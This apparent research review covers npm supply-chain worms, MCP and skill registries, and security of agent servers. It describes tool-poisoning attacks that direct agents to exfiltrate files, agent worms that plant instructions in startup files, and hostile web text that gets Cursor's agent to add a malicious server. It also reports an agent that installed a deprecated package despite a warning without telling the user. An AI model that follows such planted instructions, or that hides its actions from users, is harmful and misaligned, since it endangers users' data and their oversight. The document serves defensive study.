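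Even the number of infected packages is uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* quotes the security company Aikido's count of at least 868 packages and over 1,380 versions. Aikido counted more packages than Likhith did but fewer versions, so a later cut-off can't be the only reason the counts differ.

ChainDrop also altered the settings of the code editor Visual Studio Code and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, in an attempt to restart the worm whenever a developer opened an infected project, without another install. Unit 42 found that only the Visual Studio Code method worked in the version it examined.

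More attacks followed within weeks. On 28 August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another developer tool. In September, *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that four new npm releases contained a version of the worm that researchers had already documented. npm's blocking of known malware was therefore still unreliable a year after its introduction. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) was describing such attacks as ordinary.

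### Which defences are on by default

Registries and package managers have added several protections. Trusted publishing replaces a stored token with a short-lived credential that the registry issues only to an approved build process. A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a release. Staged publishing holds a release until a maintainer approves it with two-factor login, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

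| Defence | Where | Since | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | PyPI, the Python registry | January 2024 | Required |
| Two-factor login | npm | In stages | Some automated tokens can bypass it until about January 2027 |
| Trusted publishing | PyPI | April 2023 | Optional |
| Trusted publishing | npm | July 2025 | Optional |
| Provenance records | npm and PyPI | 2023 and 2024 | Optional for publishers, and installers don't check them by default |
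| Staged publishing | npm | May 2026 | Optional |
| 24-hour release delay | pnpm, an alternative to npm's installer | April 2026 | Default |
| Three-day release delay | Dependabot, GitHub's update tool | July 2026 | Default, except for security updates |
| Blocked install scripts | pnpm | January 2025 | Default |
| Blocked install scripts | npm version 12 | July 2026 | Default |

GitHub originally planned to let projects adopt trusted publishing on npm at their own pace, but it began urging them to adopt it after the first Shai-Hulud attack. Trusted publishing didn't stop ChainDrop, because the attacker controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and the approved build process published the infected packages with valid provenance records. When attackers compromised the popular package axios in March 2026, they used a stolen npm token, and the missing provenance revealed the attack. Checking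 provenance can therefore reveal a release made outside the usual process, but not whether the maintainer authorised the source code. All ten malicious versions that Socket reported in August also had valid provenance.

Staged publishing would have held the infected keyv release until someone approved it through npm, using a login separate from the stolen GitHub account. Two-factor login gave less protection because some tokens bypass it, and Microsoft found that ChainDrop looked for those tokens. npm plans to end direct publishing with these tokens around January 2027, according to Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026). That rule would probably have prevented much of ChainDrop's automatic spread.

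A delay before installing new releases would also have helped, since safe versions had replaced all 11 original packages within nine hours. StepSecurity's automated monitoring flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes, without depending on early victims, so malware can be detected even if everybody waits for someone else to install it first. A delay also holds back urgent repairs, which is why Dependabot exempts security updates.

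The change to install scripts is the one most like Microsoft's change to AutoRun. GitHub (2026) explained in its advance notice that npm 12 runs a dependency's script only if the developer has approved it. Otherwise, according to Gooding, npm skips the script, prints a warning and finishes the install. Some legitimate packages, including database and browser-testing tools, need approval to work. The approval command shows developers which script will run but not what it will do, and a later version of an approved package could still be malicious.

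ChainDrop appeared 27 days after npm 12 and still relied on install scripts. Computers with older versions of npm remained exposed. npm comes with Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In July the npm team hoped to add version 12 to existing Node.js releases but had not yet done so, so developers had to install it themselves, much as Windows users first had to find the AutoRun fix. Python's installer, pip, can run a package's code when it builds the package from source, but not when it installs a ready-built one.

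Attackers can also avoid install scripts. On 14 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) found a compromise of the AsyncAPI packages in which the malicious code ran when a program loaded an affected package. npm 12 doesn't block this, but the attacker has to wait until someone uses the package.

Nobody has published figures for these defences comparable to Microsoft's infection rates before and after the AutoRun update. GitHub listed its 2026 changes with the attack technique each should disrupt, but gave no count of infections prevented. Outbreaks continued after the defaults changed, but that doesn't show the protections failed, because most were optional or only weeks old.

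### How agent registries admit servers and skills

The official MCP Registry opened as a preview in September 2025. Each entry points to a package on a registry such as npm or PyPI, or to the address of a remote server, and the MCP Registry itself stores no server code. Publishers must prove that they control the name they use, through a GitHub account or a web domain, and a listed package must include the matching server name. These checks make it harder to impersonate a company, but they don't show whether a server is safe.

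When the official Registry was in preview, its maintainers left security scanning to the package registries and to other catalogues that build on it. They could remove malicious entries only after publication. They also didn't guarantee that the Registry's data would be preserved, so an entry could disappear even if its author hadn't removed it.

The major marketplaces for agent skills don't require a security review either, according to Li and colleagues, although some list hundreds of thousands of skills. In February 2026, a coordinated campaign placed credential-stealing code in at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace. Another campaign reached more than 1.7 million installations in July before anyone disrupted it. Among other things, it stole cloud credentials and package-manager tokens. Attackers could use such tokens to start another outbreak on npm.

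A scan published in January 2026 found at least one vulnerability in 26% of the 42,447 skills it covered. Vulnerabilities can result from carelessness as well as malice, so this figure is not an estimate of how many skills are malicious.

### Where the comparison with packages holds

The comparison is very close for MCP servers that run on the user's computer, because most of them are npm or Python packages. A server brings in its own dependencies, and anyone who steals its maintainer's credentials can publish a malicious update. Padilla also sees similarities with npm's early years, including rapid growth, many single-author packages and little security review.

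Users often start these servers with npx, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it. Blocking install scripts then offers little protection, because the package's main program starts immediately after installation. Release delays and staged publishing still help, since they act before the download.

Remote servers fit the comparison with packages less well. Their operators can change the code at any time without publishing a new version, so a lock file can't ensure that a client keeps using the code someone checked. Removing a remote server from a registry also doesn't disconnect the clients that already use it.

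Skills differ from packages because the agent reads them. An npm package's documentation can't do anything by itself, so scanners can concentrate on the code. A skill may contain no code and still cause harm, for example by telling an agent to copy private files into a public project. Li and colleagues point out that because a skill consists of instructions, a malicious one is hard to distinguish from the content an agent is supposed to follow. The agent may recognise and refuse a suspicious instruction, which a processor running malicious code can't do, but that protection varies between models.

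Approving a skill also covers more than approving a package's install script. In December 2025, security researchers used a skill to run real ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. After the user approved the skill once, it could read and write files, download code and open network connections without further approval.

An agent's choices also make its dependencies less predictable. A developer normally picks a package before the program runs, and the lock file records the choice. A user typically installs a collection of skills, and the agent decides during each task which ones to load, based on their descriptions. An attacker can therefore write a description that makes a skill seem relevant to as many tasks as possible. If the agent can also install new tools, a persuasive description may be enough to get it to install malicious code. A list of approved tools would limit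 this risk, but someone would have to review each tool's instructions as well as its code.

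## Laboratory experiments on connected agents

Hosts normally pass a server's tool descriptions to the model word for word, and the model tends to treat them as guidance. Whoever writes a description can therefore influence how an agent uses that tool and others. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined 11 frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents, and found that none checked descriptions for hostile content.

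Tool poisoning means placing hostile instructions in a tool description. For example, the description of a currency converter could include an instruction to send a private file to an outside address before converting anything. The attack can work even if the agent never calls the converter, because the agent can send the file with a trusted file or email tool. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, point out that users don't see these instructions. They also use the term for hostile text in a tool's results and for tools that imitate trusted ones.

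### How often agents follow poisoned descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of poisoned tools. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, added poisoned ones, and ran 1,348 cases on 20 model settings (some models appeared twice, with reasoning on and off). The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average, and the highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. The researchers recorded which tools the models chose to call, not whether any harm followed, and they tested no defences.

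The position of the hostile text also mattered. When Wang and colleagues moved attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions, the attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against one small model, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. The researchers think the moved text failed because it didn't specify when the model should act on it.

Results from 2025 are now a poor guide to the best models. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models, each through the 11 frameworks and through a direct connection. Each agent had access to a malicious MCP server and a legitimate one with tools for files and web requests. In each of 45 attack scenarios, a user made a harmless request while a planted secret lay in a shared folder. Across all 9,720 combinations of model, setup and scenario, the attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time, with rates ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable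 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

About 35% of these successes reached the researchers' stand-in for an attacker's server, and only 12% delivered the secret. In most of the others, the agent followed the instruction by calling a dummy tool that could not send anything. Every rate also applies only to cases where the user has already connected the malicious server, so 22.9% is not an estimate of how many agents attackers compromise.

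Newer models are not always safer. The three newest Claude models in the study had rates below 2%, compared with 12% to 15% for two older ones, but Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% to 43.7% between two versions of its largest model. Earlier studies had suggested that capable models were more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), for example, reports nearly 100% success against GPT-4o. The recent Claude results show that more capable models aren't necessarily more vulnerable.

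Recognising an attack does not always stop a model from complying with it. Claude Sonnet 5 complied 10 times, four of them after identifying the text as an attack. The low rates may also be partly because the scenarios used published techniques, which could have appeared in the models' training data. An attacker who adapts the wording to one model might succeed more often.

### Defences against poisoned tools

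Warnings in the prompt have had little overall effect. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 245 tasks with real MCP servers. Each task contained one attack and was repeated three times. Attack success ranged from 29.8% to 48.2%. Adding a safety prompt changed the average from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that chance could explain. The prompt helped against some attacks, such as credential theft, but made others more successful. The agents completed only 9% to 21% of their tasks while under attack, so the figures may not apply to agents that people would trust with real work.

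Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length when a server registers its tools. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Some of the attacks it missed were in another language, and others arrived in tool results, which it didn't scan.

Defences are harder to compare on a model that already resists most attacks. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), only one of 43 attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.6 model. With so few attempts, the true rate could be as high as 12%. Using a second model to judge each tool call did not improve security, but it raised the refusal rate for legitimate calls to 11.5%.

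### Instructions that spread between agents

A poisoned tool can affect many agents without any contagion between them. Researchers raised the possibility of contagion in 2024 with Morris II, a self-replicating prompt that spread between simulated email assistants. Later experiments used agents that can change their own settings and run programs.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source platform for running personal agents, on an isolated network. The agents communicated in shared chat channels, not through MCP or A2A. An infected agent tried to get another to save hostile instructions in its startup file. The second agent would then load the instructions at every restart, carry out the attacker's task and pass the instructions on to agents it met.

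Over 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attempts succeeded. The researchers tried three routes:

- **A malicious skill.** The infected agent recommended a skill from the public marketplace. This was the most successful route, at 82%.
- **A web link.** The second agent fetched the instructions from a page the attacker controlled.
- **A direct message.** The infected agent wrote out the instructions itself.

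*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* measured how far a compromise spread from agent to agent, up to a limit of five steps. It spread an average of more than four steps through skills and web pages, but three through direct messages, because the wording drifted as each model rewrote it. A skill or web page gives every agent the same copy, so the wording doesn't change.

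These chains don't establish the reproduction number R, because the researchers did not measure how many other agents a real agent interacts with. At a 63% chance of transmission, two new contacts per infected agent would put R above 1.

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm completely, while the most specific warning in the prompt only cut the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%. An agent blocked from running the harmful command could still infect others. Zhang and colleagues also examined public OpenClaw configurations and found none with the critical controls turned on. As with AutoRun, effective protection existed, but users had to enable it.

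An adapted version of the worm spread at similar rates on Hermes Agent, a framework with a separate code base. Both frameworks let an agent edit instructions that it will later follow. The weakness therefore seems to come from this shared design pattern, which a change to MCP would not remove.

In another experiment, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), the speed of spread depended mainly on how often agents took their scheduled turns. An infected agent with few permissions could also pass the attack to one with more. These agents used shared messaging too, so neither experiment shows whether A2A would help or hinder a worm. There is still little research on such attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions.

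### Keeping the model and changing the software

Wang and colleagues and Zong and colleagues compared models but kept the way of connecting them to tools the same. Shaikh and Montaruli also varied the framework. With results from all models combined, nine of their 12 set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed for reasons unrelated to any deliberate defence against poisoning:

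- **Pydantic AI (16.6%)** refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a trusted tool's name.
- **AG2 (4.6%)** rarely completed the outgoing call, even when the model requested it.
- **smolagents (34.4%)** presents tools to the model as program code, which seems to make hostile text more effective.

The Pydantic AI result quantifies the name clashes that Anbiaee and colleagues studied. A rule in the host can prevent some attacks, whichever model the host uses.

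The similar averages also hide differences within models. For a typical model, the gap between the best and worst of the nine set-ups was about 10 percentage points, and for Llama 4 Maverick it was 36.5. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites another study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, but an effect can be small on average and still be large for particular models. All 12 set-ups used MCP over stdio, so these results don't show how MCP compares with other ways of connecting tools.

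### MCP against direct function calls

Two studies compared MCP with function calling, in which a developer supplies tool definitions directly to the model.

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) ran 847 scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, with five MCP servers. They kept the tools, hostile texts and prompting method the same in both conditions.

| Type of attack | Success with function calls | Success with MCP |
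|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Attack that spreads between servers | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Average | 26.4% | 53.7% |

The averages are from *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). The original paper gives 52.8% for MCP overall, but that figure includes a fourth attack with no equivalent in function calling.

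*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite overall result in 3,250 scenarios on seven models. Attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time with function calling and 62.6% with MCP. Attacks aimed at the model succeeded more often with MCP (68.3% against 59%), but attacks on the surrounding software succeeded less often (57% against 88%). The overall rates are close to simple averages of the rates for these two categories. At these rates, MCP would be worse overall if more than about 77% of the attacks targeted the model.

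Both studies found MCP more vulnerable to attacks that work by persuading the model, but the evidence is weak. In the study by Gasmi and colleagues, two providers of function calling differed by nearly 8 points on these attacks, almost as much as function calling differed from MCP. Maloyan and Namiot don't show the exact text that models received in each condition. A model responds only to its input, so MCP could have made a model more likely to comply with an attack only by changing that text. If the text was the same, the difference would have to come from what the software did with the model's answer.

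Maloyan and Namiot also tested approval and permission rules, using attacks in which one server's output affects another server's tools:

| Rule for moving data between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction (MCP's default) | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User must approve | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No movement allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

This is more useful evidence about defaults because it shows both the protection and its drawback. The result in the middle row depends on users reading approval requests carefully, which many will not do. The paper is also inconsistent about its proposed extension to MCP. It reports the same 8.7% success rate for the extension as for a complete ban, but describes the extension as asking for approval by default.

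### Whether the model or the protocol is the cause

A rival explanation is that the models are the problem and MCP only delivers the hostile text. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives the basis for this view. A language model has no formal way to separate instructions from data, so any channel that adds text to its input can carry an attack, and MCP adds several such channels. For tool poisoning, the range from 0.4% to 49.7% among models using the same protocol strongly supports this explanation.

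Using a better model works less well against attacks that don't depend on persuading the model. In *MCPSecBench* (2025), four attacks on the protocol and its implementations, including message interception, succeeded on all three platforms tested. Zong and colleagues found that forging identity data inside the host worked against all 13 models. A better model may have no chance to refuse if the false information looks genuine or never passes through it.

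*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared older and newer models on WebMCP, a related standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. Two attacks that relied on a malicious tool being present succeeded 100% of the time on the older models, and 94% and 100% of the time on the newer ones. The average success rate of five attacks that relied on the wording of tool descriptions fell more, from 39% to 30%.

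The two explanations are compatible. A poisoned description causes harm only if the software delivers it, the model follows it and the host carries out the resulting call. Protocol rules and host defaults can block the delivery and the call, while training can stop the model from following the description. Thousands of products may also share the same model, so they all inherit its susceptibility, and one update can reduce or increase the risk in all of them.

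### An experiment that would isolate the protocol

No published comparison of MCP with function calling appears to cover the more resistant models of 2026. A better experiment would keep the model version, tools, tasks and hostile texts fixed, and randomly assign each test to function calls or MCP. Within MCP, it would change one rule at a time, such as whether the host asks for approval again after a server rewords a description. Researchers would save the exact input to the model to see whether a rule changed what the model read or what the host did afterwards. They would also run every task without an attack to measure how much useful work each rule prevented.

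Such an experiment needs many more trials on resistant models. By a standard calculation, detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 40% to 20% takes about 80 tests per condition, while detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. Including a susceptible model would make the effects of protocol rules easier to detect, and many products will probably keep using such models because they are cheaper.

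## Scans of agent servers on the public internet

The laboratory attacks mostly assumed that a user had already connected a malicious server. How often that happens in practice depends partly on how many weak or hostile servers exist. Several research groups have tried to count them, and their totals range from 279 to more than 67,000, mainly because they counted different things.

### Listings, code and live servers

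A marketplace entry is a listing that anyone may be able to submit. A code repository holds a program that someone could run as a server. A live server is a program that answers requests at a network address. The code in one repository may be running on hundreds of live servers or on none, and a company can run a live server without listing it or publishing its code.

Marketplace totals include many entries that don't work. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 16,950 server entries from six marketplaces in the summer of 2025. It discarded more than half as placeholders, unchanged copies or projects without usable code, which left 8,060. Even this number is probably too high, because the study describes 21.9% of the remaining servers as inactive for over a year. MCP was only ten months old at the time, so code that old can't have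 been written for it.

The npm package registry has no category for MCP servers, so *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) searched for packages with "mcp" in their names and kept those that used a known MCP SDK. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) searched GitHub for code that imports the Python SDK. It found 13,555 repositories and kept 279 after removing tutorials, test code and projects with little activity.

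*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) built a census of tools from GitHub and the Smithery marketplace. An AI model helped narrow 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools. Two other studies contacted live servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) was published in May, and Padilla's survey is based on scans in July.

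| Study | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Marketplace entries | 8,060 of 16,950 |
| Li and Gao | Registry entries, including packages | 67,057 |
| Taraghi and colleagues | GitHub repositories using the Python SDK | 279 of 13,555 |
| Stein | Repositories and marketplace entries | 19,388 of 73,338 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live addresses | 7,973 of 28,715 |
| Padilla | Live servers | 640 |

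The figure of up to 200,000 servers in OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* is an estimate of exposure, so it doesn't belong in this table.

Studies of code can cover many servers with little effort, but their automated warnings need checking. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* examined the code of 19,000 servers from GitHub. An AI model reviewed a random sample of 2,287 warnings and upheld only 438, which researchers then reviewed by hand. Code also doesn't show how an operator has set up a server, such as whether it is behind a firewall.

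### How a scan finds a live server

Zhou and colleagues used Shodan and FOFA, two search engines that index devices and services on the internet. Their scan had three steps:

1. They searched for traces of MCP, such as the header `mcp-session-id`, and found 28,715 addresses.
2. They sent each address an `initialize` message, the start of the MCP handshake, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.
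3. They recorded whether each server asked for credentials, and of what kind.

Padilla searched 11 sources, including GitHub, npm, marketplaces and the public logs of web certificates, and confirmed each server with the same handshake. He then called the tools of 414 servers with test inputs to look for vulnerabilities.

Both methods miss servers on private networks and all servers that use the stdio transport, which may be the majority. They also miss some public servers. Padilla cites the scanning company Censys, which counted more than 21,000 MCP addresses in May 2026. Future scans will need another test for servers that have dropped the handshake.

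### Two figures for missing logins

Zhou and colleagues report that 40.55% of live servers exposed their tools without authentication, while Padilla reports that 91.8% lacked OAuth. Both figures can be correct because OAuth is only one way to protect a server. Many operators instead require an API key or a fixed token, which works like a password. These servers count as protected in the first figure and as lacking OAuth in the second.

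Both studies contain the data for a closer comparison:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.55% (5,545 of 7,973) | 91.8% (380 of 414) |
| No credential of any kind | 40.55% (3,233 of 7,973) | 23% (106 of 464) |

The 106 servers are among the 464 found in a single scan on 21 July. Padilla overstates the problem by calling the 91.8% "unauthenticated".

The remaining difference in the first row may be because he didn't test servers that answered the handshake with an authentication error, which is a normal response from a server that uses OAuth. Removing four fifths of the OAuth servers from the larger sample, and nothing else, would raise the share without OAuth from 70% to 92%.

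In the second row, the difference goes the other way. Padilla counted servers that let a stranger call a tool. By his account, the earlier scan called no tools. A server that shows anyone its list of tools but requires a key to use them could therefore count as open in the earlier scan and closed in Padilla's.

Some open servers are meant to be public. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database that the operator had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and street addresses. The researchers don't say how many servers they examined, so their findings don't show what share of open servers expose private data.

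### The 119 servers behind the 96.6%

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers for nine types of OAuth flaw and found at least one in every server. Client registration was the most common problem, with flaws in 115 servers, or 96.6%. This percentage doesn't apply to all 2,428 live servers that used OAuth, because the researchers narrowed the group considerably:

- They kept only the 1,118 servers that advertised Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a client register itself without anyone's approval. Testing the others would have meant registering with each one by hand.
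- They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to require no login and seven that behaved abnormally.
- They could not test another 573, including 316 with strict company access controls.

All 119 servers therefore offered the feature in which the flaw occurs. The 115 flawed servers make up 4.7% of those with OAuth, and nobody has measured the rate among the rest. The duplicates also suggest that there are fewer separate services than the 7,973 live addresses.

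On 114 servers, anyone could anonymously register a client with any return address. An attacker could register their own website as the return address, send someone a link to the genuine login page, and receive the authorisation code if that person approved. This is close to how open registration is meant to work, since a login service that accepts unknown clients can't easily tell which addresses are legitimate. Restricting addresses to an approved list would block some legitimate clients.

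The 96.6% thus mostly measures a design weakness. It is also the clearest sign of inheritance in any of these scans, because nearly all the developers who adopted the same registration method ended up with the same exposure.

Other flaws were failures to enforce protections:

| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Accepts a login without PKCE, or with a weaker form of it | 81 (68%) |
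| Approval page doesn't show where the code will go | 72 (61%) |
| Accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 (24%) |
| Mishandles a second login to an outside service | 18 (15%) |
| Lets someone use the same code twice | 6 (5%) |

The paper's total of 325 flaws is slightly off, because its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

Zhou and colleagues cite for comparison OAuch, a 2022 study of ordinary OAuth providers by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen. It found at least one unaddressed threat at 97 of 100 providers, so having some flaw is about as common outside MCP. Its researchers bypassed PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. But the MCP figure may include servers that never supported PKCE, and the two studies used different tests four years apart.

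### Vulnerabilities and vanishing servers

Padilla called tools and found 68 vulnerabilities that he confirmed by hand and reported to the maintainers. Nineteen were public when he wrote the paper. One server could have several vulnerabilities, so 68 is not the number of vulnerable servers among the 414.

He describes three servers that lacked basic checks on input. A document-search tool passed its input straight to a database, so a crafted query returned extra records. Another tool would fetch any address it was given, apparently including an internal one where a cloud provider issues credentials. The third server copied user input into the instructions for its own language model. The first two flaws are long-standing types of web vulnerability, which a developer could just as easily introduce in a custom connector.

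The automated results are less certain. Padilla lists 47 servers with findings related to tool poisoning but doesn't say how many had deliberately hostile descriptions, so we can't use that count to estimate how often users meet the attacks that researchers staged in the laboratory. He also counted 687 tools that seemed, from their names and descriptions, to run system commands without requiring a credential. Some of these tools may run in a sandbox, where a stranger could do little damage.

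Of the 464 servers in the scan of 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as website previews, automated tests and programs on developers' laptops. His scanner may also have missed servers that were restarting or slow to respond. The first two scans found at most 212 servers, and the totals imply that at least 151 of them appeared in neither of the later two scans. Either servers disappear even faster than 41.6% in three days, or the scanner often misses them.

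A server that disappears hasn't necessarily been fixed, and it may return elsewhere with the same flaw. The servers he rated critical lasted longer than the rest. Only nine of those 41 were gone after three days, compared with 184 of the other 423. He suggests that people were using these critical servers for real work.

### What the tools can do

A missing login matters more if a stranger can change or delete something. Stein had an AI model sort tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human experts agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

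Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, though they make up only 36% of published tools. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, explain much of the rise. They account for 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads.

The download figures cover 3,854 servers and don't show which tools agents went on to use. They mostly concern packages that people run on their own computers, while the scans cover remote servers. The download figures therefore can't be combined with the share of open servers to conclude that 65% of the tools on open servers can change things.

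In the census, official servers from established companies offer under 5% of the tools but account for 45 million of 78 million downloads. If use of remote servers is similarly concentrated, the 40.55% figure may mainly reflect servers that hardly anyone uses.

### Evidence of inherited flaws

Guo and colleagues looked for shared dependencies and warned of a monoculture. Their clearest example is Spring, a framework that had a critical flaw in 2022 and was used by most of the Java servers. But only 126 of the 8,060 servers (1.6%) were written in Java. JavaScript and Python together accounted for more than 93%, and many of those servers used the same few libraries to check inputs or make web requests.

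Servers that share a language don't necessarily share flaws. The study recorded the dependencies that developers declared but didn't test whether known flaws were exploitable. Much other software also uses these libraries. A flaw in one of them would affect MCP servers because their developers chose that library, and it would probably have affected custom connectors in the same way.

Tracing a flaw from a server to the products that use it is even harder. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) points out that applications have no standard file for listing their MCP servers, and that no vulnerability database covers those servers. A security team can search its projects for a faulty npm package much more easily than for a faulty MCP server.

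Servers may also share mistakes without sharing code. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Claude Code was involved in 69% of the AI-assisted servers. In the earlier programming experiments, programs that AI agents wrote separately failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance, but nobody has tested whether this happens among MCP servers.

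Outdated knowledge in a model can also spread a flaw. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, November 2026) describes the security company Glow Labs' study of coding sessions. In one case, a developer asked for a GitHub server, and the agent chose an abandoned example server by Anthropic instead of GitHub's own. Glow Labs saw the same pattern in several coding products, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

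Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have taken the old name from its training data, and in the rest the user had asked for it. The 98% therefore doesn't show how often agents install or suggest deprecated servers.

The deprecated servers contain four serious flaws. The worst, in a server for controlling a browser, lets a malicious instruction make the agent run any command on the user's computer. The maintainers archived that server in May 2025 and won't fix the flaw. Developers and automated systems have downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, although Zorz reports no known attacks. Deprecation warnings may not help much, since one agent read such a warning, installed the package anyway and didn't tell the user.

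Other evidence suggests that most faults in MCP servers have little to do with the protocol. Taraghi and colleagues sorted 3,282 bug reports and found that 407 (12%) concerned MCP. The figure is only a rough guide, because the reports cover all kinds of bugs in fairly popular Python projects, and the researchers left out faults in the SDKs.

### Comparing MCP with the alternatives

The scans show that thousands of servers are open and that some expose private data. They don't show whether MCP made such failures more or less common, because none of the researchers scanned similar services without MCP. Web services in general wouldn't be a fair comparison, since many MCP servers are new and experimental.

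A better comparison would use companies that offer the same data through both an MCP server and an ordinary web interface. With permission, researchers would run the same tests on both to see whether a stranger could read data, whether a credential allowed more than it should, and whether unsafe input reached the database. They would need to compare the two at a similar age, because an older interface has had more time for repairs. Outsiders can rarely see custom connectors, so to study those, researchers would need access to companies' code from before and after the switch to MCP.

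Researchers could test inheritance by recording the SDK and version behind each server. Padilla says the usual template for new servers creates them without a login. Suppose the maintainers of the Python SDK made login the default, and the share of open servers among new Python projects fell from 40% to 15%. If the share among new JavaScript projects fell from 40% to 35% with no change to that SDK's default, the new Python default would explain about 20 percentage points of the fall in Python. The AutoRun data allowed a similar comparison because Windows 7 already had the safer setting.

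MCP could also lower the failure rate while raising the number of failures. Suppose that without MCP, companies would have built 1,000 custom connectors, 40% of them open to strangers. Because MCP makes the work easier, they instead build 8,000 servers, 30% of them open. The failure rate would be a quarter lower, but the number of open systems would be 2,400 instead of 400.

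## Reported failures in agent software built on MCP

Vulnerability reports cover far fewer systems than scans do, but they show how a particular failure happens and who can fix it. The most disputed report about MCP concerns the stdio transport, in which the client starts the server as a program on the same computer. In April 2026 OX Security called this design a critical flaw in the protocol, but Anthropic replied that the software was behaving as expected.

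### How a setting becomes a command

To add a local server, a user normally adds an entry to the host's configuration. The entry names a program, such as `python`, and its arguments, such as the location of the server's code. Cantina, a security company, found that the official Python and TypeScript SDKs pass this entry to the operating system, which starts the program with the user's permissions. Neither SDK checks that the program is an MCP server. If it isn't, the client reports an error, but by then the program has already run.

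This creates a new danger when a product lets outsiders influence the entry. For example, a company might put an agent-building tool on its website and let visitors add MCP servers through a form. A visitor could then enter a command that sends the company's access keys to an outside address, and the company's computer would run it. There is no new danger if only the computer's owner can edit the entry, since the owner can already run any program.

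An agent can also change the configuration itself. Cantina describes a flaw of this kind that the makers of the code editor Cursor disclosed:

1. The editor's agent reads hostile text, for example on a web page.
2. The text persuades the agent to add a new server to the MCP configuration file.
3. The editor starts the program named in the new entry.
4. The program runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read the source code, passwords and cloud credentials that the developer can read.

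Cursor's makers fixed this by stopping the agent from changing such files without the user's approval.

### What OX Security found

OX lists ten vulnerabilities in products that use stdio, and rates nine of them critical and one high. Outsiders could reach the configuration in several ways:

| How an attacker reaches the configuration | Products | Fixed, according to OX |
|---|---|---|
| Through the product's web interface | Agent Zero, Bisheng, Fay Framework, GPT Researcher, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat | Bisheng |
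| Through settings that a logged-in user submits | LiteLLM | LiteLLM |
| By adding arguments to a permitted command | Upsonic | None |
| Through hostile text that a coding agent reads | Windsurf | None |
| By intercepting a connection and changing the transport type | DocsGPT | DocsGPT |

The list has Bisheng and Jaaz under the same CVE number, which identifies a vulnerability in a public catalogue. This is probably a mistake, since they are different products. OX's researchers also ran commands on six live production platforms. These tests show that attacks were possible, but not that criminals had carried any out.

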